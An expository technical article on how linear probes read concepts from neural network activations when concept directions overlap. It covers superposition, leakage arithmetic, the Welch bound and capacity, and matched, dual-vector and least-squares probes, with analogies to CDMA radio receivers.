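# Reading Concepts from Neural Network Activations with Linear Probes When Concept Directions Overlap

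## What a linear probe reads when concept directions overlap

A linear probe is a simple tool for finding out what a neural network's internal state contains. A neural network processes its input, such as a sentence or an image, in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for an input is the activation vector, h, and the length of the list, d, is the layer's number of dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, d is 4,096. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, at least in large language models, so a probe combines all the entries. It multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The weights form the probe vector, b, and the sum, the inner product b·h, is the probe's reading. Researchers choose b so that the reading tracks a concept, such as the sentiment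 of a film review or the birth year of a person in the text.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a diagnostic in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of image networks and found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Researchers have since turned probes into safety monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), these monitors can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent in a language model, often earlier and with less computation than a classifier that works on the text. But overlapping concept directions make a probe respond to the wrong concept. For example, a deception probe that also responded slightly to fiction would raise false alarms on novels.

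### Concepts as directions

Most work with probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activation space. Older models of word meaning already suggested this, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the idea its current form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

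In this picture, each concept i has a feature direction a_i, the vector that the network adds to the activations when the concept is present. The network scales this vector by the concept value z_i, which measures how strongly the input expresses the concept and is zero when it is absent. Elhage and colleagues argue that representing concepts as directions suits neural networks because linear functions make up most of what a network computes and a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. Sparse autoencoders search for these directions without labels by learning to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

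A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can write about nearly anything presumably needs far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. If a layer represents m concepts and m is larger than d, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks, one of which had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored additional features along overlapping directions.

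The angle between concept directions matters for a linear probe, however the individual neurons respond. Overlap between directions is easy to confuse with single neurons responding to several concepts, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with a small example. Two concepts start on the two axes of a plane, and both are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, so a probe can read each concept perfectly.

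Two facts limit how much overlap disturbs the readings. First, the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension d, for any fixed tolerance. Second, concepts are sparse, meaning that at most k of the m concepts are active on any one input, with k much smaller than m. A layer might store 100,000 concepts, but if only 20 are active at once, at most 20 can disturb a reading. Sparsity makes the disturbance rarer and smaller, but a single active concept still shifts the readings of all the concepts whose probes respond to its direction.

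### Signal, leakage and noise

Written out, the picture is an additive model of the activation vector:

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m + noise

Taking the inner product with the probe vector b_i splits the reading of concept i into three parts, a decomposition that Shi and colleagues also use:

b_i·h = (b_i·a_i) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (b_i·a_j) z_j + b_i·noise

The term (b_i·a_i) z_i is the signal. It equals the concept value exactly when b_i·a_i is 1. The sum over the other concepts is the leakage, which much of the literature calls "interference" or "cross-talk". Each active concept j contributes its value times b_i·a_j, the response of probe i to one unit of concept j. A positive response raises the reading and a negative one lowers it, so contributions from several concepts can add up or partly cancel.

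The noise term deserves some suspicion. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, treats it as random and independent of the concepts, which is convenient for proofs. In a trained network it has to absorb everything that the list of concepts leaves out. A concept that nobody thought to list ends up in the noise, and there is nothing random about it. (Fitted probes usually add a constant to the reading as well. That amounts to subtracting the average activation first, and it changes nothing in the split.)

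Suppose two concepts have directions a_1 and a_2 of length 1, set 80 degrees apart. If a_1 is (1, 0), then a_2 is (cos 80°, sin 80°), or about (0.174, 0.985). The simplest probe for the first concept is that concept's direction, b_1 = a_1, which gives a matched reading. This probe responds to its own concept with 1 and to the other concept with the cosine of the angle, about 0.174. Without noise, the readings are as follows:

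| Value of concept 1 | Value of concept 2 | Reading of probe 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.174 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.521 |

The first probe still reads 0.174 on an input that contains only the second concept. An input that contains only the first concept, at strength 0.174, would produce the same reading, so the reading alone cannot show which concept produced it. A monitor that counts the first concept as present when the reading is above 0.5 would be right on the first three inputs but raise a false alarm on the fourth, where the first concept is absent and the second is strong. If the directions were 100 degrees apart, the reading for the second concept alone would be −0.174, and the probe would underestimate the first concept whenever the second was also present.

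The leakage depends on b_i·a_j, the dot product of one concept's probe and another concept's direction, and a probe need not lie along its own concept's direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" and a "happy" concept whose directions are not at right angles. They tilt the cat probe until it is at right angles to the happy direction, and the happy probe until it is at right angles to the cat direction, which makes both readings exact. In the example above, b_1 = (1, −0.176) removes the leakage.

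Linear probes cannot read every concept exactly at once in a layer with more concepts (m) than dimensions (d). Exact readings would require the m-by-m table of responses b_i·a_j to have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which would make all m rows linearly independent. But the vectors b_i and a_j have only d entries each, so the table can have at most d linearly independent rows. Some error therefore remains whichever probes one chooses, and the practical question is how large it is on the inputs that occur.

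### Storing a concept, reading it, and using it

Discussions of linear representations often conflate three claims: that a network stores concepts linearly, that a probe can read them linearly, and that the network itself uses them. Garg and colleagues distinguish the first two. Linear storage means that the network's activations are a sum of feature directions weighted by concept values. Linear access to concept i means that a single fixed probe vector b_i can recover the concept's value z_i to within a chosen error on every input in a specified set, usually all inputs with at most k active concepts.

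Storage does not guarantee access. The smallest demonstration comes from Shi and colleagues, who squeeze two concepts into a single dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that h = z_1 − z_2. Each concept is independently present or absent, with values 1 and 0. The storage is linear by construction. Yet the best possible linear reading accounts for only half the variance of either concept, and this stays true however rare the concepts are. A decoder that cuts off negative values does much better when both are rare, because it errs only when the two occur together. Garg and colleagues prove that the gap persists at scale: to cover every combination of k active concepts, linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k, against growth in proportion to k for a suitable nonlinear decoder. (The requirement for typical inputs is milder.)

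A linear probe can also predict a quantity accurately when the model does not store it along a single direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicted that number with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. The probe had found a direction along which the curve advances steadily.

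A probe's accuracy also depends on how the experimenter defines the concept, and a low score can mean that the probe was trained on the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and others on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99 percent on the same network.

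There is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a network uses every concept a probe can read. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They then took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe direction with the component from another person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards that of the second person. The probe fitted by ordinary least squares had the lowest reading error of those they compared, but swapping along its direction left the error of the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights read the birth year less accurately, but swapping along its direction reduced the error of the predicted decade to 7.1.

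Overfitting may explain part of the first probe's good score, because Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples and scored the probe on the same examples. But they found the same pattern in a toy network for which they could enumerate every input up to a fixed length, leaving no sampling error, so overfitting cannot be the full explanation.

A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct picked up part of what drives the model's answers, along with a good deal that does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. They ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The top hundred of each ranking had only twelve features in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one. Removing shared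 features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped it on about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped it on 1 percent. The exact overlap is only a rough guide, because the study tested one model under an instruction to deceive and the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately.

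A network can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, the patches containing objects influenced the predicted count even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same patches, but changing those patches had little effect on the prediction. A probe's success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a network relies on a representation.

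### Where the additive model breaks down

The additive model is an assumption. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. To avoid this problem, they propose making each claim about a particular model, layer, concept and set of inputs. That seems right for a probe, since a change in any of the four can change what leaks into the reading.

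*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes an exception to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Small recurrent networks that had to memorise a sequence encoded the token at each position by the magnitude of a vector, in layers like those of an onion, so no fixed direction isolates a token. The smallest networks learned only this solution, but larger ones learned to store tokens in separate linear subspaces, so the counterexample may be a poor guide to big models.

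Concepts that need several dimensions are the more important exception for language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use these circles for calendar arithmetic. The additive form can still hold if such a concept has a plane instead of a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that curved arrangements are ubiquitous in language models and affect their output.

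Researchers disagree about how much of the curvature is meaningful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features, without any circular concept behind them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves like seven separate states with nothing in between, so it may not be a true circle. Mentioning a clock time moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, though neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

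## Predicting the leakage from the angles between directions

Where the additive model holds, the angles between feature directions determine how much each concept leaks into the other readings. The arithmetic is simplest when the readings are matched, meaning that each probe vector is the concept's own feature direction (b_i = a_i), and every direction has length 1. We can always choose length 1 by rescaling the concept values. For example, if a network adds a vector of length 3 for some concept, we can divide the vector by 3 and multiply the concept value by 3.

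The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Probe i therefore responds to one unit of concept j with cos θ_ij, where θ_ij is the angle between a_i and a_j, and the reading becomes

a_i·h = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j cos θ_ij + a_i·noise

So concept j leaks z_j cos θ_ij into the reading of concept i. Near a right angle, each degree of tilt adds about 0.017 to the cosine:

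| Angle between the directions | Leakage from a concept of value 1 | Leakage from a concept of value 10 | Value at which the leakage reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.17 | 57 |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.87 | 11.5 |
| 80° | 0.174 | 1.74 | 5.8 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 5.00 | 2 |

Leakage scales with the strength of the concept that leaks, as well as with the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 85 degrees the cosine is about 0.087, so the leakage is mostly harmless when the concepts have similar strength, but it can swamp a weak concept when the other is much stronger. Suppose a text is faintly sarcastic, with a value of 0.2, and heavily political, with a value of 10. The sarcasm probe reads 0.2 + 10 × 0.087 = 1.07, and more than four fifths of that comes from politics. The politics probe reads 10 + 0.2 × 0.087 = 10.02, so the leakage from sarcasm is negligible.

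### Adding up many concepts

When many concepts are active, the leakage depends on whether their contributions add up or cancel. Suppose every concept value lies between −1 and 1, and let μ be the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Each active concept other than the target then contributes at most μ, so the leakage from k active concepts is at most kμ, or (k − 1)μ if the target is one of the k. Garg and colleagues use this worst-case bound to show that linear readings can be accurate when the directions are nearly orthogonal.

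Some arrangements reach the bound. For example, k other directions can each have the same small component μ along a target direction a_i, with their remaining parts at right angles to one another. Each of the k directions then has a cosine of μ with a_i and only μ² with the others, so no two directions overlap much. But when all k concepts are active at full strength and the target is absent, the target's probe outputs exactly kμ.

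The leakage is typically much smaller. We assume that the directions are random and that the contributions have independent signs. The leakage is a sum of terms z_j cos θ_ij, so its square is the sum of the squared terms plus products of different terms. The products average to zero because each is as likely to be positive as negative. The squared terms depend on cos² θ_ij. If we rotate the space so that a_i lies along the first axis, cos θ_ij is the first coordinate of a_j. The squares of the d coordinates of a_j add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. With k active concepts of value 1, the mean squared leakage is therefore k/d and the typical size is √(k/d).

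In a layer with d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. A hundred other active concepts of value 1 produce a typical leakage of √(100/4096), about 0.16. If their cosines with the target are all 1/64 and have the same sign, the leakage is 100/64, about 1.6, which is more than the target contributes at full strength. The individual overlaps in this second case are no larger than usual, but they add up instead of partly canceling because their signs agree.

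Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, derived the full distribution of matched readings for random directions with normally distributed entries and k active concepts of value 1. For a given length of the activation vector, the readings of the absent concepts are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation close to √(k/d). The readings of the present concepts are centred close to 1 with nearly the same spread. Even a typical leakage of 0.16 is therefore a problem when reading many concepts at once. With m = 100,000 and k = 100, a cut-off of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Nearly all of the 100 present concepts exceed it, but so do about 70 of the 99,900 absent ones.

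The assumption of independent signs may not hold. Many concepts are either absent or present to some positive degree, so their contributions to the reading can cancel only if their cosines differ in sign. The cosines are fixed once the network is trained. If a certain kind of legal document always activates the same hundred concepts at the same strengths, they shift the reading by the same amount every time, and averaging over more such documents does not remove the shift. The √(k/d) rule describes the spread across varied sets of active concepts, so it does not give the error on one recurring set.

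### Concepts that occur together

Concepts in real text come in bundles. A recipe brings in food, quantities and instructions together, and such co-occurrence changes the size of the leakage. For fixed directions, the leakage is a weighted sum of concept values, and the usual rule for the variance of a weighted sum gives

Var(leakage into i) = Σ_j cos² θ_ij Var(z_j) + Σ_{j≠l} cos θ_ij cos θ_il Cov(z_j, z_l)

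where j and l run over the concepts other than i. Shi and colleagues give the corresponding matrix formula for all readings at once. If the concepts vary independently, only the first sum remains.

Weak correlations among many concepts are enough to make the covariance terms account for most of the leakage's variance. Suppose that n concepts have the same variance, the same cosine with the target, and a pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of the leakage is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the concepts were uncorrelated. For a hundred concepts and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so the standard deviation of the leakage more than triples.

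The signs of the cosines matter here too. If two concepts always appear together with equal strength, one at 85 degrees to the target and the other at 95, their leakage cancels exactly. Training can also reduce interference among features that occur together. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, two groups of ten co-occurring features had to share ten dimensions. The network gave the features within each group nearly orthogonal directions, so most of the overlap was between features of different groups.

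Co-occurrence with the target also matters, because it makes the leakage rise and fall with the target. If a concept at 85 degrees always accompanies the target at equal strength, the probe reads 1.087 z_i. The probe looks very accurate on such data because its reading is proportional to the target and only 8.7% too large. The error becomes visible only on inputs where the two concepts differ in strength.

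Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the mean squared error depends on the distribution of concept values only through their second moments, which are the averages of the squares z_j² and of the products z_j z_l. A concept that is present on 1 percent of inputs with a value of 10 has the same average square as a concept that is always present with a value of 1. At 85 degrees, the rare concept shifts the reading by 0.87 on a few inputs, while the constant one shifts it by 0.087 on every input, which subtracting a constant can correct. The mean squared error is the same in both cases if it includes the average shift, so the largest errors are worth checking too.

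### How large the overlaps are in a random set

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution of the cosine c between two random directions in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). After rescaling, the angles are very close to normally distributed from about five dimensions up. With d = 4,096, roughly two thirds of all pairs are within 0.9 degrees of a right angle.

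The coherence μ depends on the most extreme pair, however, and 100,000 directions form about five billion pairs. A short argument that Garg and colleagues include bounds it. Let each entry of each direction be 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a fair coin. The cosine of a pair is then an average of d independent random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

P(|cos θ_ij| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

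There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for μ gives

μ = √((4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d)

For d = 4,096, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the result is 0.116, so with 99 percent confidence every pair of directions is between about 83 and 97 degrees apart. The result depends on the number of concepts only through its logarithm, so a million concepts would raise it to just 0.125. This calculation is the basis for the claim that a layer has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions.

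Adding up the failure probabilities of all pairs could in principle give a very loose bound, but here the bound is only slightly loose. Under the limiting distribution that Cai and colleagues derived for the smallest angle, the largest cosine in a random set of this size is about 0.10 in a typical draw and about 0.11 in the most extreme 1 percent of draws.

The worst-case rule gives a poor guarantee at this coherence. For k = 100, kμ is 11.6, more than seventy times the typical leakage of 0.16. Part of the gap arises because the rule assigns every active concept the most extreme cosine in the whole set. For a single target, the hundred largest cosines sum to between 5 and 6 under the normal approximation. That is still too large to be a useful guarantee, but an input would have to activate almost exactly those hundred concepts out of 100,000 to produce it.

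### The best possible arrangement

A careful designer could presumably do better than chance. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how much better. For m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with m larger than d,

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

*Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) shows that the proof requires only the trace and rank of the m-by-m matrix G, which has cos θ_ij in row i and column j.

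1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the trace of G is m. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. The directions have only d entries each, so at most d eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. If at most d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, with the minimum when there are d equal numbers.
4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries of G, which is m from the diagonal plus the squared cosines between different concepts.

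Together these steps give

Σ_{i≠j} cos² θ_ij ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

The sum has m(m − 1) terms, so the average squared cosine is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest squared cosine is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

Three directions in a plane are the smallest interesting case. The bound is √(1/4) = 1/2, and directions 120 degrees apart reach it, with every cosine equal to −1/2. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that leakage remains even at the optimum. Each probe's reading is its own concept's strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. When all three concepts are equally strong, their vectors cancel, so all three readings are zero and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input.

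For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0153:

| | Random directions | Lower limit for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square cosine | 0.0156 | 0.0153 |
| Largest absolute cosine | at most 0.116 (99% confidence) | 0.0153 |
| Typical leakage from 100 independent concepts | 0.156 | 0.153 |
| Worst-case bound kμ for k = 100 | 11.6 | 1.53 |

Careful arrangement could shrink the largest cosine by a factor of about 7.6 at most, but it could reduce the typical leakage by only 2 percent. In a layer with many more concepts than dimensions, random directions already have nearly the smallest possible mean squared cosine. (With m only twice d, the mean for a random set is twice the minimum.) The worst-case leakage also remains large under the best arrangement. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) extends the Welch bound to the sum of a direction's largest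 cosines, for small numbers of them. This extension implies that, in any arrangement, the hundred largest cosines add up to at least 1.53 for at least one concept.

Even the Welch bound of 0.0153 may not be attainable. A set of directions attains it only if all the cosines between them have the same absolute value and all the nonzero eigenvalues of G are equal. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) notes that these frames exist for some numbers of vectors and dimensions and provably don't for others, and that the general question of when they exist is open.

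The Welch bound also becomes too low when m is very large, because it levels off at 1/√d while the true minimum coherence keeps rising. Garg and colleagues quote a theorem by Noga Alon which implies that a coherence of μ requires a dimension of at least order log m / (μ² log(1/μ)). Random directions achieve the same coherence with a dimension of order log m / μ², so for very large sets the best arrangement reduces the required dimension by at most a factor of order log(1/μ).

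Borobia and colleagues argue that an average overlap close to the Welch minimum does not show that a network has organised its concepts well. Their deliberately useless example takes d directions at right angles and assigns each of them to several concepts. The average squared cosine is exactly at the minimum, yet no probe of any kind can tell apart two concepts that share a direction. The average can also be low when only a few pairs overlap severely. Random directions come close to the minimum without any training, and all 40 sets of directions that Borobia and colleagues took from trained models had more unavoidable leakage than random sets of the same shape.

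### Sharing the dimensions among the concepts

The Welch bound describes the set as a whole. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a score for each concept, which they call its capacity and interpret as the fraction of a dimension that the network allocates to it:

C_i = (a_i·a_i)² / Σ_j (a_i·a_j)²

Here the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality". For directions of length 1 it simplifies to

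C_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} cos² θ_ij)

A concept at right angles to all others scores 1. Each concept in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each of the three directions 120 degrees apart scores 2/3. Five directions spread evenly in a plane score 2/5 each. In each of the last two examples, the scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, d.

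A short version of the proof starts by dividing each row of the table G by its length, which turns the diagonal entry of row i into √C_i. The rescaled rows have length 1 and still lie in a space V of at most d dimensions. Since √C_i is the component of the i-th coordinate axis along the i-th rescaled row, C_i is at most the squared length of that axis's projection onto V. The squared lengths for all m axes add up to the dimension of V, so the sum of the C_i is at most d.

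Because the total of the scores is limited, lowering one concept's overlaps beyond a certain point means raising another's. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each concept scores about 0.039 and the total is about 3,935, so random directions already reach 96 percent of the limit.

Scherlis and colleagues show that the score C_i is the squared correlation between the matched reading and the concept value, if there is no noise and the concept values are uncorrelated and have equal variances. A score of 0.039 then means that the reading accounts for only 4 percent of the concept's variation, but the probe can still detect the concept if it is rare. Suppose that each concept is present with a value of 1 on one input in a thousand, so that about a hundred are active at a time. When the concept is present, its probe reads about 1, give or take 0.16, which stands out from the usual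 reading near zero. The correlation is low because the concept is absent on 999 inputs out of 1,000, while leakage disturbs the reading on all of them. Whether 4 percent is a bad result depends on whether the probe is meant to estimate the concept's value on every input or only to detect when the concept appears.

The score also doesn't show whether the overlap comes from one concept or many. A concept scores 1/2 if one other concept has exactly the same direction, or if 4,096 other concepts each have a cosine of 1/64 with it. The probe cannot distinguish the two concepts in the first case, while in the second each of the other concepts shifts the reading by only 0.016 on its own.

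The formula also discards the signs of the cosines by squaring them, and it doesn't account for which concepts occur together. Two concepts with opposite directions each score 1/2 regardless of how often they occur together. But they are easy to tell apart if they never do, whereas both probes read zero on every input if they always occur together at equal strength.

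## Choosing the probe vector when the directions are known

A matched reading uses only the concept's own direction. Someone who also knows the other concepts' directions can tilt the probe away from them. This reduces leakage but lengthens the probe vector, which makes it pick up more noise. In practice, one has to estimate the directions or fit the probe to labelled examples, but assuming the directions are known shows how well a linear probe could do.

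### Cancelling one other concept

Take two directions of length 1 at an angle θ. The dual vector for the first concept gives 1 on a_1 and 0 on a_2. To construct it, subtract from a_1 its component along a_2. The remainder, a_1 − cos θ a_2, is at right angles to a_2, and its inner product with a_1 is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. Dividing by sin²θ gives

b_1 = (a_1 − cos θ a_2) / sin²θ

With the dual vector, the reading is z_1 plus noise, however strong the second concept is. In the earlier example of a faintly sarcastic and heavily political text, the matched sarcasm probe read 1.07, while the dual vector reads the true value, 0.2.

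If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the standard deviation of the noise in a reading is σ times the length of the probe vector. For two unit concept directions at an angle θ, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length sin θ, so the dual vector has length 1/sin θ. Compared with a unit-length probe, the dual vector increases the noise by less than half a percent at 85 degrees, doubles it at 30 degrees, and multiplies it by 5.8 at 10 degrees.

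Suppose the noise is independent of the concepts. The mean squared error of the matched reading is E[z_2²] cos²θ + σ², and that of the dual vector is σ²/sin²θ. Subtracting σ² from both leaves E[z_2²] cos²θ against σ² cos²θ/sin²θ, so for any angle other than 90 degrees the dual vector is better exactly when

E[z_2²] sin²θ > σ²

A small angle between the concept directions favours the matched reading. Leakage increases as the directions get closer, but the noise added by removing it increases faster.

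The better choice of probe vector can depend on which inputs are used to average E[z_2²]. Suppose a deception probe sits at 80 degrees to a fiction direction in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and a hundred other concepts are active at a time, each with a value of 1. If nobody has listed those hundred concepts, they act as noise with a variance of about 100/4096, or 0.024. On novels, where fiction has a value of 1, the left side of the condition is 0.97, and the dual vector reduces the mean squared error from 0.055 to 0.025. If only one input in a thousand is fiction, the left side averages 0.001 over all inputs, and the matched reading has the lower error by less than 0.001. A developer who worries about false alarms on novels should choose the probe by its error on novels.

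### Cancelling many concepts

With more concepts, let r_i be the part of a_i that is at right angles to all the other directions. The dual vector is r_i divided by its squared length:

b_i = r_i / ‖r_i‖²

This probe multiplies the noise variance by 1/‖r_i‖². *Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2007) gives the same factor for radio signals and notes that it equals the i-th diagonal entry of G⁻¹, the inverse of the table of cosines.

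The increase in noise can be much larger than the pairwise angles suggest. Suppose that a_2 and a_3 are at right angles and that a_1 is 46 degrees from each of them. Cancelling only a_2 or only a_3 makes the noise 1.4 times as large. But a_1 lies almost in the plane of the other two, so cancelling both leaves a remainder of length 0.19 and makes the noise 5.4 times as large.

If the directions are random and the probe cancels n other concepts, the squared length of the remainder is about 1 − n/d, so the noise variance grows by a factor of about d/(d − n). In 4,096 dimensions, cancelling 100 concepts raises the variance by 2.5 percent, and cancelling 2,048 doubles it.

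Cancelling even a small share of the concepts can increase the total leakage, because it lengthens the probe, and a longer probe responds more to every concept that is still uncancelled. For example, with 100,000 equally strong, uncorrelated concepts in random directions, the leakage variance of a matched reading is about 100,000/4,096, or 24.4 times the mean square of one concept. If the probe cancels 100 of them chosen at random, the remaining 99,900 leak with a variance of about 99,900/3,996, or 25.0 times that mean square. Cancelling a concept makes sense only if it is much stronger or more common than average on the inputs that matter.

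### The least-squares compromise

The dual vector removes leakage at any price in noise, and the matched reading ignores leakage altogether. The least-squares probe minimises the sum of all the errors, E[(b_i·h − z_i)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b_i to zero gives the condition E[hhᵀ] b_i = E[z_i h]. If the concepts are uncorrelated with mean zero and s_j stands for E[z_j²], the solution is

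b_i = s_i C⁻¹ a_i, where C = Σ_j s_j a_j a_jᵀ + σ²I

The matrix C is the average of hhᵀ, so it describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Multiplying a_i by C⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. When the noise is very large, C is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the probe points along a_i, as in the matched reading. As the noise goes to zero, the probe approaches the dual vector, if one exists.

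The following mean squared errors are for two uncorrelated concepts with a mean square of 1, at an angle of 60 degrees:

| Noise variance σ² | Matched reading | Dual vector | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.238 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
| 2.00 | 2.250 | 2.667 | 0.686 |

At a noise variance of 0.75, the matched and dual readings both have an error of 1, the same as always answering zero. Least squares more than halves this error, but most of the improvement comes from scaling the reading down rather than from changing the probe's direction. Multiplying either the matched or the dual reading by one half already reduces its error to 0.5. Scaling down helps someone who wants an accurate estimate of the concept value, but makes no difference to someone who only compares the reading with a cut-off, because they can scale the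 cut-off by the same factor.

When concepts are correlated, the vector s_i a_i in the formula becomes Σ_j E[z_i z_j] a_j. The probe therefore starts from a mixture of directions and may respond to concepts that usually occur with the target. This response lowers the average error as long as the concepts continue to occur together, but it is leakage on an input where the other concept appears without the target.

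### The same three readers in radio

Radio engineers worked out all three readers decades ago for a problem with the same equation. In code-division multiple access, many phones transmit at once in the same frequency band. The system assigns each phone a signature, a fixed list of numbers, and the phone multiplies its signature by the symbol it is sending. The receiver records the sum of the scaled signatures plus noise. The signatures correspond to the feature directions, and the symbols correspond to the concept values.

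The matched reading corresponds to the matched filter in engineering, the dual vectors form the decorrelator, and the least-squares reader is known in radio as the linear minimum mean-square-error receiver. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, credit the decorrelator to Lupas and Verdú and the least-squares reader to Madhow and Honig. *Reduced-Dimension Multiuser Detection* (2011) writes all three as a matrix applied to the matched readings. The matrix is the identity for the matched filter, G⁻¹ for the decorrelator, and the inverse of G plus a noise term for least squares. Guo and Verdú (2005), in *Randomly Spread CDMA*, obtain all three from one formula by changing the receiver's assumed noise level. An infinite level gives the matched filter up to scale, the true level gives least squares, and zero gives the decorrelator.

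A phone next to the antenna can drown out a distant one, just as the political content drowned out the sarcasm. The decorrelator avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include signal strength. Least squares also handles it, because it suppresses stronger interfering signals more.

The methods differ in what one must know to use them. According to Karakasis and Saad, the decorrelator requires every user's signature, and the usual formula for the least-squares receiver also requires the signal strengths and the noise variance. But Wang and Poor showed in 1998 that a receiver needs only the signature of the user it is meant to detect, because it can estimate the rest from the received data. For a network, one can likewise estimate C from a large sample of unlabelled activations and compute C⁻¹a_i without identifying any other concept. This gives the least-squares probe up to scale if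 the target is uncorrelated with everything else. But the method is sensitive to errors in a_i. If the assumed direction is slightly off, the probe suppresses part of the target as if it were interference.

### More concepts than dimensions

When m exceeds d, the m concepts cannot all have dual vectors, because the table M of responses b_i·a_j has at most d linearly independent rows, while the identity matrix I has m. A concept still has a dual vector if its direction is not a linear combination of the other concepts' directions, but at most d − 1 concepts can meet this condition.

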